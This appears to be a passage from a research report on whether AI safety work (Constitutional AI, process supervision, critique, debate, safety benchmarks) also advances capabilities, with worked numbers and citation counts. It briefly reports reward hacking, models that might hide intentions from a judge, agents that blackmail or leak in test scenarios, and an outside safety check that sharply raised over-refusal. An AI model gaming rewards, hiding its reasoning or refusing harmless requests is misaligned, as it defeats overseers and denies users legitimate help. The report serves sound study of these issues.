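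The proposal also relies on researchers recognizing a dangerous finding in advance, which Hobbhahn and Chan admitted is often hard. Suppose two findings out of 100 would greatly help capabilities, and reviewers hold back ten, including one of those two. They prevent about half of the harm, but also keep nine other findings from most of the people who could have built on them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad publication does. There is little sign so far of a very harmful one, though the field was young and not very successful when most of this debate took place.

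Reviewers would have found the induction heads result difficult to judge. It was a basic insight into how transformers work, so under the proposal they would have leaned towards circulating it to a limited group first. That might have delayed H3 a little, but state-space researchers already had the recall task and could have found the weakness in their models without help. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers outside the trusted group would have gone without one of their field's best-known results.

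Interpretability research can also improve capabilities through its general influence on engineers, which leaves no single finding to hold back. Some commenters thought that work by Chris Olah, who led much of Anthropic's interpretability research, had shaped how engineers think about neural networks, and noted that many university courses include it. Others replied that courses include it because it is interesting and well presented, and that engineers learn more from practical advice about debugging and software. Two commenters discussed betting on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would make a top-ten reading list compiled from a survey of good machine learning engineers. The one who doubted it offered even odds, though their own estimate was about four to one against. The other, who considered Olah's influence substantial, would accept the bet only at two to one in their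 own favour.

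## Scalable oversight, AI feedback and the training of reasoning models

Scalable oversight research can improve models more directly than interpretability research can, because it usually produces a way to score a model's work, and developers can train a model on almost any score. Safety researchers have developed such scores by asking AI systems to judge answers, marking reasoning step by step, and training models to find flaws.

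### AI judges and written principles

RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Instead, they wrote a "constitution" of around ten short principles and had a model apply them.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, so it would go along with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then tell it to remove the harmful content, and the revised answer advises against hacking. They repeated these steps with randomly chosen principles, then trained a pretrained model to imitate the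 final revisions.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chose the one that better fitted a principle. The judge's probabilities served as labels. If the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B, the Bradley–Terry loss used in RLHF is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The rest of the training worked like ordinary RLHF, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm.

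Bai and colleagues had a clear safety motive. They wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, since some models may come to exceed human abilities. They also wanted an assistant that explained its refusals instead of dodging the question, and rules that outsiders could read. Finally, they wanted to be able to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels, which would appeal to any product team.

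There is also good evidence that a competitor used the method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used "the constitutional AI approach" for tasks that software cannot check, with the model's own votes as feedback. The company reported that this significantly improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations, but gave no figure for the gain.

DeepSeek then extended AI feedback to helpfulness, which Anthropic had relied on people to judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that V3 judged each pair of answers four times, and that the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a reward model for its reasoning model, R1. In the final round of training, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, rose from 62% to 88%, while its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only from 78% to 80%. The round also included other training, and AlpacaEval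 uses an AI judge, which may favor a model trained on another AI's judgments. DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

By 2025, researchers were also training models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with the help of a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an answer that met the essential one and avoided the pitfall but missed the other two would earn 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Showing a judge model the whole rubric and asking for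 a single mark out of ten worked better than this weighted sum.

On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, a small model trained this way scored 35.9%. It scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% when the judge had only a reference answer, and 32.0% when it had only a rubric written without a reference answer. Together, the two added only twelve points, compared with about eight for each alone.

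Rubrics written for each question differ from a constitution, which applies the same general principles to every question. The closest equivalent to a constitution in the same study, a fixed list of general criteria, did worse than these rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues present their method as an extension of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a maths problem has a rubric with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct. They also note that evaluation benchmarks already used rubrics for individual questions. Rubric rewards could therefore have come from these two sources without Constitutional AI.

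Developers of large commercial models now use something similar. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese companies. DeepSeek used rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify, while GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and consistency over long conversations. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model trained to do research with search tools, whose judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Most of these criteria concern quality, not safety. It is hard to trace how much Anthropic's work influenced these systems, because companies only partly document this training and researchers have not agreed on what distinguishes a constitution from a rubric.

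Constitutional AI is therefore a good example of adopted safety research, with a stated safety purpose and a named user. There is weaker evidence that AI feedback would have come much later without it. As Bai and colleagues pointed out, the reward in RLHF already comes from a model that imitates human judgements. Once language models could judge answers reasonably well, using them to do so was an obvious way to save money, and somebody would probably have tried it within months.

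### Marking each step

Models sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A DeepMind model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in its reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day". Outcome supervision, which is based only on the final answer, would reward this solution, while process supervision would penalize the faulty step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gave a safety argument for process-based feedback. An assistant rewarded for how satisfied its users eventually say they are could get more reward by nudging them towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later change in what users want does not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favour manipulation. People also have to understand a step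 to approve it, which should keep the model's reasoning understandable.

The DeepMind team tested both kinds of supervision on primary-school word problems. Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, tested both on harder problems, using models based on GPT-4 and far more human labels. In the comparisons below, a language model wrote about 100 solutions to each problem and a reward model helped select one.

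| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Primary-school maths | Recent school science exams and maths competitions |
| Human labels for steps | About 10,000 | About 800,000 |
| Correct with outcome supervision | 85.2% | 63.8% |
| Correct with process supervision | 85.9% | 72.9% |

In the DeepMind study, process supervision barely changed how often the final answer was right. Among solutions with a correct answer, 3.5% contained a reasoning error, compared with 4.4% under outcome supervision, but the human annotators disagreed too often for this difference to mean much. Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Checking the reasoning was apparently easier to learn than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned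 that this might be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

OpenAI's reward model estimated the probability that each step of a solution was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with five steps at 95% each scores 0.77, while one with four steps at 99% and one at 30% scores 0.29, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. The team used these scores to choose among many solutions to each problem, and answered 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

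The two OpenAI reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison in the table is not entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on smaller models, using the large process-supervised model instead of human labellers. This let them label the same solutions both ways, and process supervision did better at every quantity of data. The results also suggest that DeepMind saw so little difference because a small amount of process supervision works about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

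OpenAI's team said the method had a "negative alignment tax" because it was safer and also performed better, and hoped its performance would lead more developers to adopt it. If developers had adopted it for that reason, the capability spillover would have been intended. The team also released its labels to encourage further alignment research.

Researchers outside AI safety were also working on the idea. In *On the Advance of Making Language Models Better Reasoners* (2022), Li and others had already trained a model to check individual steps, with labels from a program that compared intermediate results. In DeepMind's tests, this method did slightly worse than using human labels, with 15.9% of final answers wrong instead of 14.1%.

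Later researchers also moved away from human labels, which are slow and expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common replacement, in which a model continues a solution many times from a given step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This makes step-by-step marking much cheaper, but it loses most of the safety benefit DeepMind wanted. The score depends on whether a step leads to a good outcome rather than whether a person understands and approves of it.

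### What reasoning models used

DeepSeek's experience is evidence against the idea that today's reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, grew out of process supervision. The company trained R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 model, with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches without anyone grading its individual steps.

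DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, a step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates training. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that these failures do not prove the approach cannot work.

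This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later. DeepSeek also found process reward models good at choosing among answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale training. Training demands much more of a reward model, because the model being trained keeps adapting to the reward model's mistakes.

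R1 could still have benefited indirectly from process supervision. Its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, which might have included good reasoning. To check whether this was necessary, DeepSeek ran similar training on a small maths model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Training on final answers can therefore improve reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model.

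Less is known about OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, four months before R1. OpenAI said that it trained o1 to reason in a chain of thought using large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1's performance improved with more training and more computing time per answer. It did not disclose how it rewarded the reasoning. OpenAI lists Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe, all main authors on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, among o1's foundational contributors. What they had learned about maths, data and reward models probably helped, whether or not o1 used process rewards. This is a plausible case of spillover through people, but outsiders cannot estimate how much time it saved.

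Process reward models remain in use for other purposes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several ways to use them while a model is answering, such as keeping only the most promising partial solutions or stopping weak ones early. Researchers also continue to combine them with training, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). OpenAI's study also produced a standard maths benchmark, MATH-500, made up of the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back. R1 scored 97.3% on it.

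### Critique and debate

Step-by-step marking needs somebody who can recognize a bad step. DeepMind's researchers thought people might need help from AI to mark harder work. They suggested debate as one method, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018).

The method is appealing because the person judging between the two AI systems needs to follow only one line of argument. If a claim rests on ten others, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. But if one debater says the case is sound, the other can pick the weakest claim at each level, so the judge has to examine only six. In complexity theory, a judge who can check short proofs can settle problems in the class NP. Irving and his co-authors showed that with perfect debaters the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer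 scientists believe is much larger. Real debaters are not perfect, however, and a person may find a misleading argument more persuasive than a true one.

In a small experiment, a simple classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

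Critique is a simpler version in which one AI system points out flaws. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries, and people who read these criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Larger models could also use their own criticisms to write better summaries, so the skill that helped evaluators could directly improve a model's work.

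OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT (2024). It trained the model on bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code and described. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone.

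OpenAI said at the time that it was starting to use similar critics to help label RLHF data. Better labels should make a better chatbot, but the company did not publish a measurement of this. Another hint comes from Lightman and colleagues, who first trained their large models on a collection of mathematical text. Its largest component was about 500 million tokens of "critiques grading data", but the researchers did not explain where this data came from or test how much it helped.

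AI judges are a clearer case of critique being used to train deployed models. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model compares its own answers against written criteria and learns from the result. Some newer reward models write out a rubric and their reasoning before they give a score. These systems resemble the safety work, but they could equally have developed from the widespread use of language models to grade benchmarks. There is even less evidence that debate has been used to train deployed models. Neither of DeepSeek's reports describes training a model by debate, and the published experiments have mainly tested whether debate helps a judge reach the right answer. The documented gains from critique have so far been mostly for evaluators. Gains in deployed models are plausible but have not been measured.

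### Why developers want better oversight

DeepSeek's account shows why this field is so prone to spillover. Pure reinforcement learning worked well where a program could check the answer, but DeepSeek had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing. For those, it relied on human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and hoped somebody would develop a more robust reward model. Scalable oversight researchers are trying to build something very similar. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also presents rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers.

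Some researchers welcome the overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated post aimed partly at capabilities researchers, recommends scalable oversight and process supervision as topics that advance both capabilities and alignment. It also asks how to extend Constitutional AI from improving safety to improving quality, which is close to what DeepSeek did.

Safety researchers can reply that checking work people cannot judge is a separate problem. A company may be content with a reward that is right on average, but a safety researcher worries that a model will find the exceptions. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one bad answer in 100. If a model tries 100 different bad answers and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reinforcement learning will then make any bad answer the judge approved more common.

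Companies care about this too, as DeepSeek's trouble with reward hacking shows, but mainly when it hurts test scores or annoys customers. They have much less reason to look for errors that please everyone and don't lower benchmark scores. Research on such errors is therefore less likely to advance capabilities than research on maths, where bad reasoning usually produces a wrong answer that is easy to detect. Much of the work on process supervision has been about maths because it is easy to measure, so the record may overstate how much oversight research on other subjects would advance capabilities.

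### From reasoning back to safety

Safety research has also drawn on advances in capabilities. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) used the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o-series models to make them safer. The researchers gave a model user requests with the relevant safety rules and had it reason about how the rules applied. A judge model that was also given the rules selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and trained a model on the selected examples, so that it learned to recall the rules by itself. They next used reinforcement learning with a judge that was given the rules but not the model's reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might teach the model to hide its real intentions.

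OpenAI reported that o1 was harder than GPT-4o to trick into giving harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Like Constitutional AI, the method uses written rules and an AI judge, but it needed a model that could reason at length, so an advance in general capabilities improved safety.

Better reasoning does not make a model safer by itself. In DeepSeek's own tests, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training. DeepSeek then added an outside check, which sent suspicious conversations to V3 along with 11 written safety standards. This cut R1's unsafe answers to 8.5% but raised the share of requests refused from 5.6% to 27.3%.

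## Whether safety gains can be separated from capability gains

DeepSeek's R1 was more capable than V3 but less safe, so capability and safety do not always improve together. A single pair of models is weak evidence of how often this happens. Estimating the frequency requires measuring both, which most safety papers have not done.

### Two measurements for each method

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure capabilities as well as safety. The capability measure could be accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, or the reward a system earns in Atari games.

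Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it saw in training so that an operator can step in before it makes a mistake. Detectors are usually scored by the probability that they rate a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input. Among ordinary image models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher can improve detection just by training a more accurate model. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also showed that researchers can improve detection without much change in accuracy.

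Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models gain one point of detection for each point of accuracy, and that a model starts with an accuracy of 75 and a detection score of 80. One method raises detection to 88 and leaves accuracy unchanged. Another raises detection to 88 and accuracy to 83. Both papers can report an eight-point gain in safety, but the second method has made the model no safer than an ordinary model with an accuracy of 83, which would also score 88 on detection.

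Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim as improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", though they use the phrase loosely. A literal ratio would be misleading, because it would be infinite for a method that raised detection by a tenth of a point and left accuracy unchanged. Distance above the trend is more informative, and it is eight points for the first method and zero for the second.

This test works best for a method that changes a model. Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads explained existing networks, so there was no capability gain to report, and H3 came later. The result also depends on which capabilities the researcher measures. InstructGPT scored worse on some public benchmarks but was much better at what customers wanted.

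### Safety scores across many models

If scores on a safety benchmark mostly rise with general capabilities, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice and tried to identify which benchmarks allow it.

The researchers began with a table of scores that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, maths and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out. They then calculated the first principal component, the set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the columns vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise scaling up the weights would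 always increase the variation. The researchers used each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, with safety scores adjusted so that higher meant safer. A benchmark's capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the capability ranking. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if they are reversed.

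Here is an invented example with five models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 65 | 0 | 45 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 55 | −0.35 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.35 | 55 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 70 | 50 |

The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Because there are only two benchmarks and their scores are positively correlated, the first principal component gives each a weight of 1/√2. Model E is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, so its capability score is (1.5 + 1.5)/√2 = 2.12. Model B is half a standard deviation below average in maths and half above in knowledge, so its score is 0.

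When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For resistance to flattery, Σd² is 34 and the correlation is −70%. A developer who replaced model A with model E could report a 40-point gain in truthfulness without having done any safety research, but resistance to flattery would fall by 30 points.

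Ren and colleagues applied the method to 27 base models, which had only been through pretraining, and 26 chat models. A single capability score accounted for 78% of the variation in benchmark results among the base models and 71% among the chat models, so it is a reasonable summary. These are some of their 2024 results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
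|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
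| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities.

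If safety and capabilities were strictly inseparable, every row would show a strong positive correlation. The top half of the table fits that claim, but the bottom half contradicts it. The negative correlations are stronger evidence against the claim than correlations near zero would be. They mean that the more capable models of 2024 were more inclined to flatter and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so more capability will not fix these problems by itself.

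Ren and colleagues suggest one possible pattern, that ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of what is right while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test its behavior. But they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capabilities.

"Safetywashing" includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use both in experiments on scalable oversight. Scores on both correlate highly with general capabilities. This does not show that oversight methods are capability methods, because the scores reflect how many questions a model gets right alone, not how well a person can supervise it. The correlations do support a narrower worry, that researchers who judge an oversight method by how much it raises accuracy on these tests are using a measure of capability, as they did in much of the work on process supervision.

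Sometimes the choice of metric decides the answer. One common measure of how well calibrated a model's confidence is, the Brier score, can be split into two parts. If a model is right with probability p when it states confidence c, these are the averages of

(p − c)² and p(1 − p).

The first part is the calibration error, and the second gets smaller as a reasonably accurate model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its total is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but gives every answer a confidence of 99%. Its total is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower totals are better, so the overconfident model scores much better despite its worse calibration.

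Ren and colleagues found that chat models' performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used only the square root of the score's calibration term. A researcher who wants to improve calibration without rewarding general accuracy can therefore use this measure instead of the full Brier score.

A simpler remedy would be to compare safety methods only on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such practices last, because early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capabilities, but later researchers went back to metrics that did not. They want anyone who makes a new safety benchmark to publish how strongly its scores correlate with capabilities.

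### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models does not show whether a particular safety technique raised capabilities. If larger models are already more honest than smaller ones, honesty will have a high capabilities correlation. A training method that made every model ten points more honest and no better at anything else would produce a pure safety gain, but it would leave that correlation unchanged, because adding ten points to every score does not change the ranking.

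The correlation between truthfulness and capability also does not show which one influenced the other. Better reasoning might make models more truthful, work on truthfulness might improve their general question answering, or extra computing power might improve both. Computing power is a strong candidate because it had a 96.5% correlation with the capability score among base models, and it predicted MT-Bench results about as well as the capability score did among chat models. To learn what RLHF did to GPT-4, it is much more useful to compare the model before and after RLHF, as OpenAI did with its exam results.

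The estimates are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 70%. The real uncertainty is greater because models from the same developer share data and methods, so they are not independent.

Later work on AI agents shows that such numbers can change as more models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. With 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true value may not have changed. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but this apparent trade-off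 disappeared when the set grew to 18.

The metric mattered as much as the choice of models. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Its correlation with MMLU, a knowledge test, was 0.71 when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they scored only the safe ones. By the benchmark's official metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. A low correlation with capabilities therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety well.

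Models with similar capabilities can differ greatly in safety. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large scored 47% and 44% on GPQA, but their safety scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, were 0.78 and 0.24. Developers' choices are a natural explanation, though Wang and colleagues caution that none of their results is causal. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models in their main comparison and was one of the weakest on GPQA.

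The broadest follow-up to *Safetywashing* largely supports it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks on the same safety topic. The main exceptions were benchmarks for refusal of harmful requests and for over-refusal (refusing harmless ones). Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Similarly, DeepSeek's outside check made R1 safer but also made it refuse more. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

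The bias benchmark BBQ shows how capability gains can be mistaken for safety gains. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, so they can present better reasoning as less bias.

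Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and that a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared topic did. Format may explain part of the contrast in the 2024 results, since several of the tests that tracked capabilities were multiple-choice and the jailbreak tests used free responses. It cannot explain all of it, because MT-Bench tracked capabilities closely and also uses free responses, which a language model marks.

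*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the *Safetywashing* data for a set of safety benchmarks that do not track capabilities. It reports that most had very low correlations with one another, although three jailbreak tests correlated strongly. Safety in these tests is a collection of loosely related properties, so a method's safety gains may be separable from capability gains for some properties but not others.

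### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Safety and capabilities could also be inseparable because safety researchers depend on capability progress, as Anthropic argued. In response to a similar argument, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that many neglected safety problems do not require new capabilities, and that for the rest, safety researchers could let others advance capabilities and then use the results.

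A 2026 analysis examined how far AI safety research depended on frontier models, the most capable available at the time. It used a language model to rate the central results of 521 safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025. There was enough evidence to rate 477 of them. Of those, 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model. Another 32.9% benefited from stronger models, but weaker ones were enough to establish the main finding. The remaining 64.4% used older or smaller models, or none.

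Highly cited papers depended more on strong models. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model and 47.9% benefited from a stronger one. Dependence also varied widely by field. None of the 43 theoretical papers gained much from stronger models, and neither did about 86% of interpretability papers, but most papers on evaluating models did. Research on controlling and monitoring AI systems needed frontier models most often, at 8.9%, presumably because it is hard to test safeguards on a model too weak to get around them.

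The ratings are shaky, since the analyst checked ten by hand and agreed with only five. All five disagreements were about whether stronger models had helped, and the model's rating was higher in four of them, so the 32.9% may be too high. The check provides almost no evidence about the 2.7%, because at that rate ten random papers would include on average only about 0.27 papers that needed a frontier model. Rewording the model's instructions is a better test of that figure. With two versions of the instructions, the model rated none of a sample of 100 papers as frontier-dependent, and with a version written to find more such work, it rated 5% that way. But the data exclude unpublished research inside the leading companies, where such work is most likely to be.

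Even if the ratings are right, they refute only part of the companies' argument. They are strong evidence that most safety researchers do not need the very latest model, but much weaker evidence that safety research does not need capability progress, because an ordinary model in 2025 could do things that no model could do in 2019. The share of papers that gained little from stronger models was 88% before 2023. It fell to 61% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had given researchers something new to study, and has barely changed since. Safety research may therefore need capabilities to advance but be able to follow some years behind.

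### A rule for grants

The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals, excluded projects that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The call offered $20 million over two years for safety research, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

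*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the programme, describes this rule as excluding research with high capabilities externalities, but the rule's wording is narrower. It excludes a project that makes a system safer by making it more accurate, like the second method in the anomaly-detection example, but not one that improves safety directly and also gives other people ideas for better models. A study like Olsson and colleagues' could have qualified, since the call welcomed research on the internal logic of trained models. Applicants had to explain how they would demonstrate safety, but the listed requirements did not include measuring any effect on capabilities.

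NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Ren and colleagues later found that resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capabilities, so the programme ruled out some of the work that best fitted its own rule.

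## What publication and citation counts show

Publications provide some record of whether the people who build more capable models used anything from safety research, which benchmark scores cannot show. Calculating a rate from publications requires counting the safety papers and then tracing how they were used. Several groups have counted the papers, but very little tracing has been done.

### Counting safety papers

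In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model used titles and abstracts to sort 55,794 papers into four groups: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety group.

The share of papers on safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, not counting that year's NeurIPS). Interpretability was the largest subfield, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with 286. Scalable oversight had 164.

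This rapid growth complicates estimating how often spillover happens, because about 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later and spillover can take years. Learning from human preferences, for example, took five years to get from Christiano and colleagues' paper to ChatGPT. If ten papers had spilled over so far, all from before 2024, they would be 0.4% of all 2,328 papers but nearly 5% of the 215 that are old enough to have had much chance of spilling over.

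The classifier also judged papers by topic, and a title and abstract often don't say why the authors did the work. So the team searched the full texts for links to known safety organizations and funders. It confirmed a link for about 600 papers, roughly a quarter of the total, and thought it had missed about a tenth of the affiliations. The share of papers with a confirmed link fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Many of the other authors may also have had a safety purpose, but nobody has checked.

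Counting only conference papers leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The data also omit most of the best-known safety papers that may have advanced capabilities. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al.) came out in 2017, before the data begin, and Anthropic released its papers on induction heads and Constitutional AI outside these conferences.

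Researchers at Georgetown University have searched more widely for safety papers. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups papers by their citations to one another. They searched it for safety keywords, read samples from the most promising groups, and kept eight, with 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a trained classifier and a broader definition of AI safety, and found about three times as many papers.

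| Count | Literature covered | Safety papers | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 classification | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Toner and Acharya | AI research worldwide, to 2021 | 15,197 | Under 1% |

ETO uses the broadest definition but reports a fairly low share, because it compares safety research with a much larger body of AI research. For 2025 alone, the 2026 classification gives 6.1%, which is close to Silva and Oduro's figure for that year but about half the figure in *Brainrot*.

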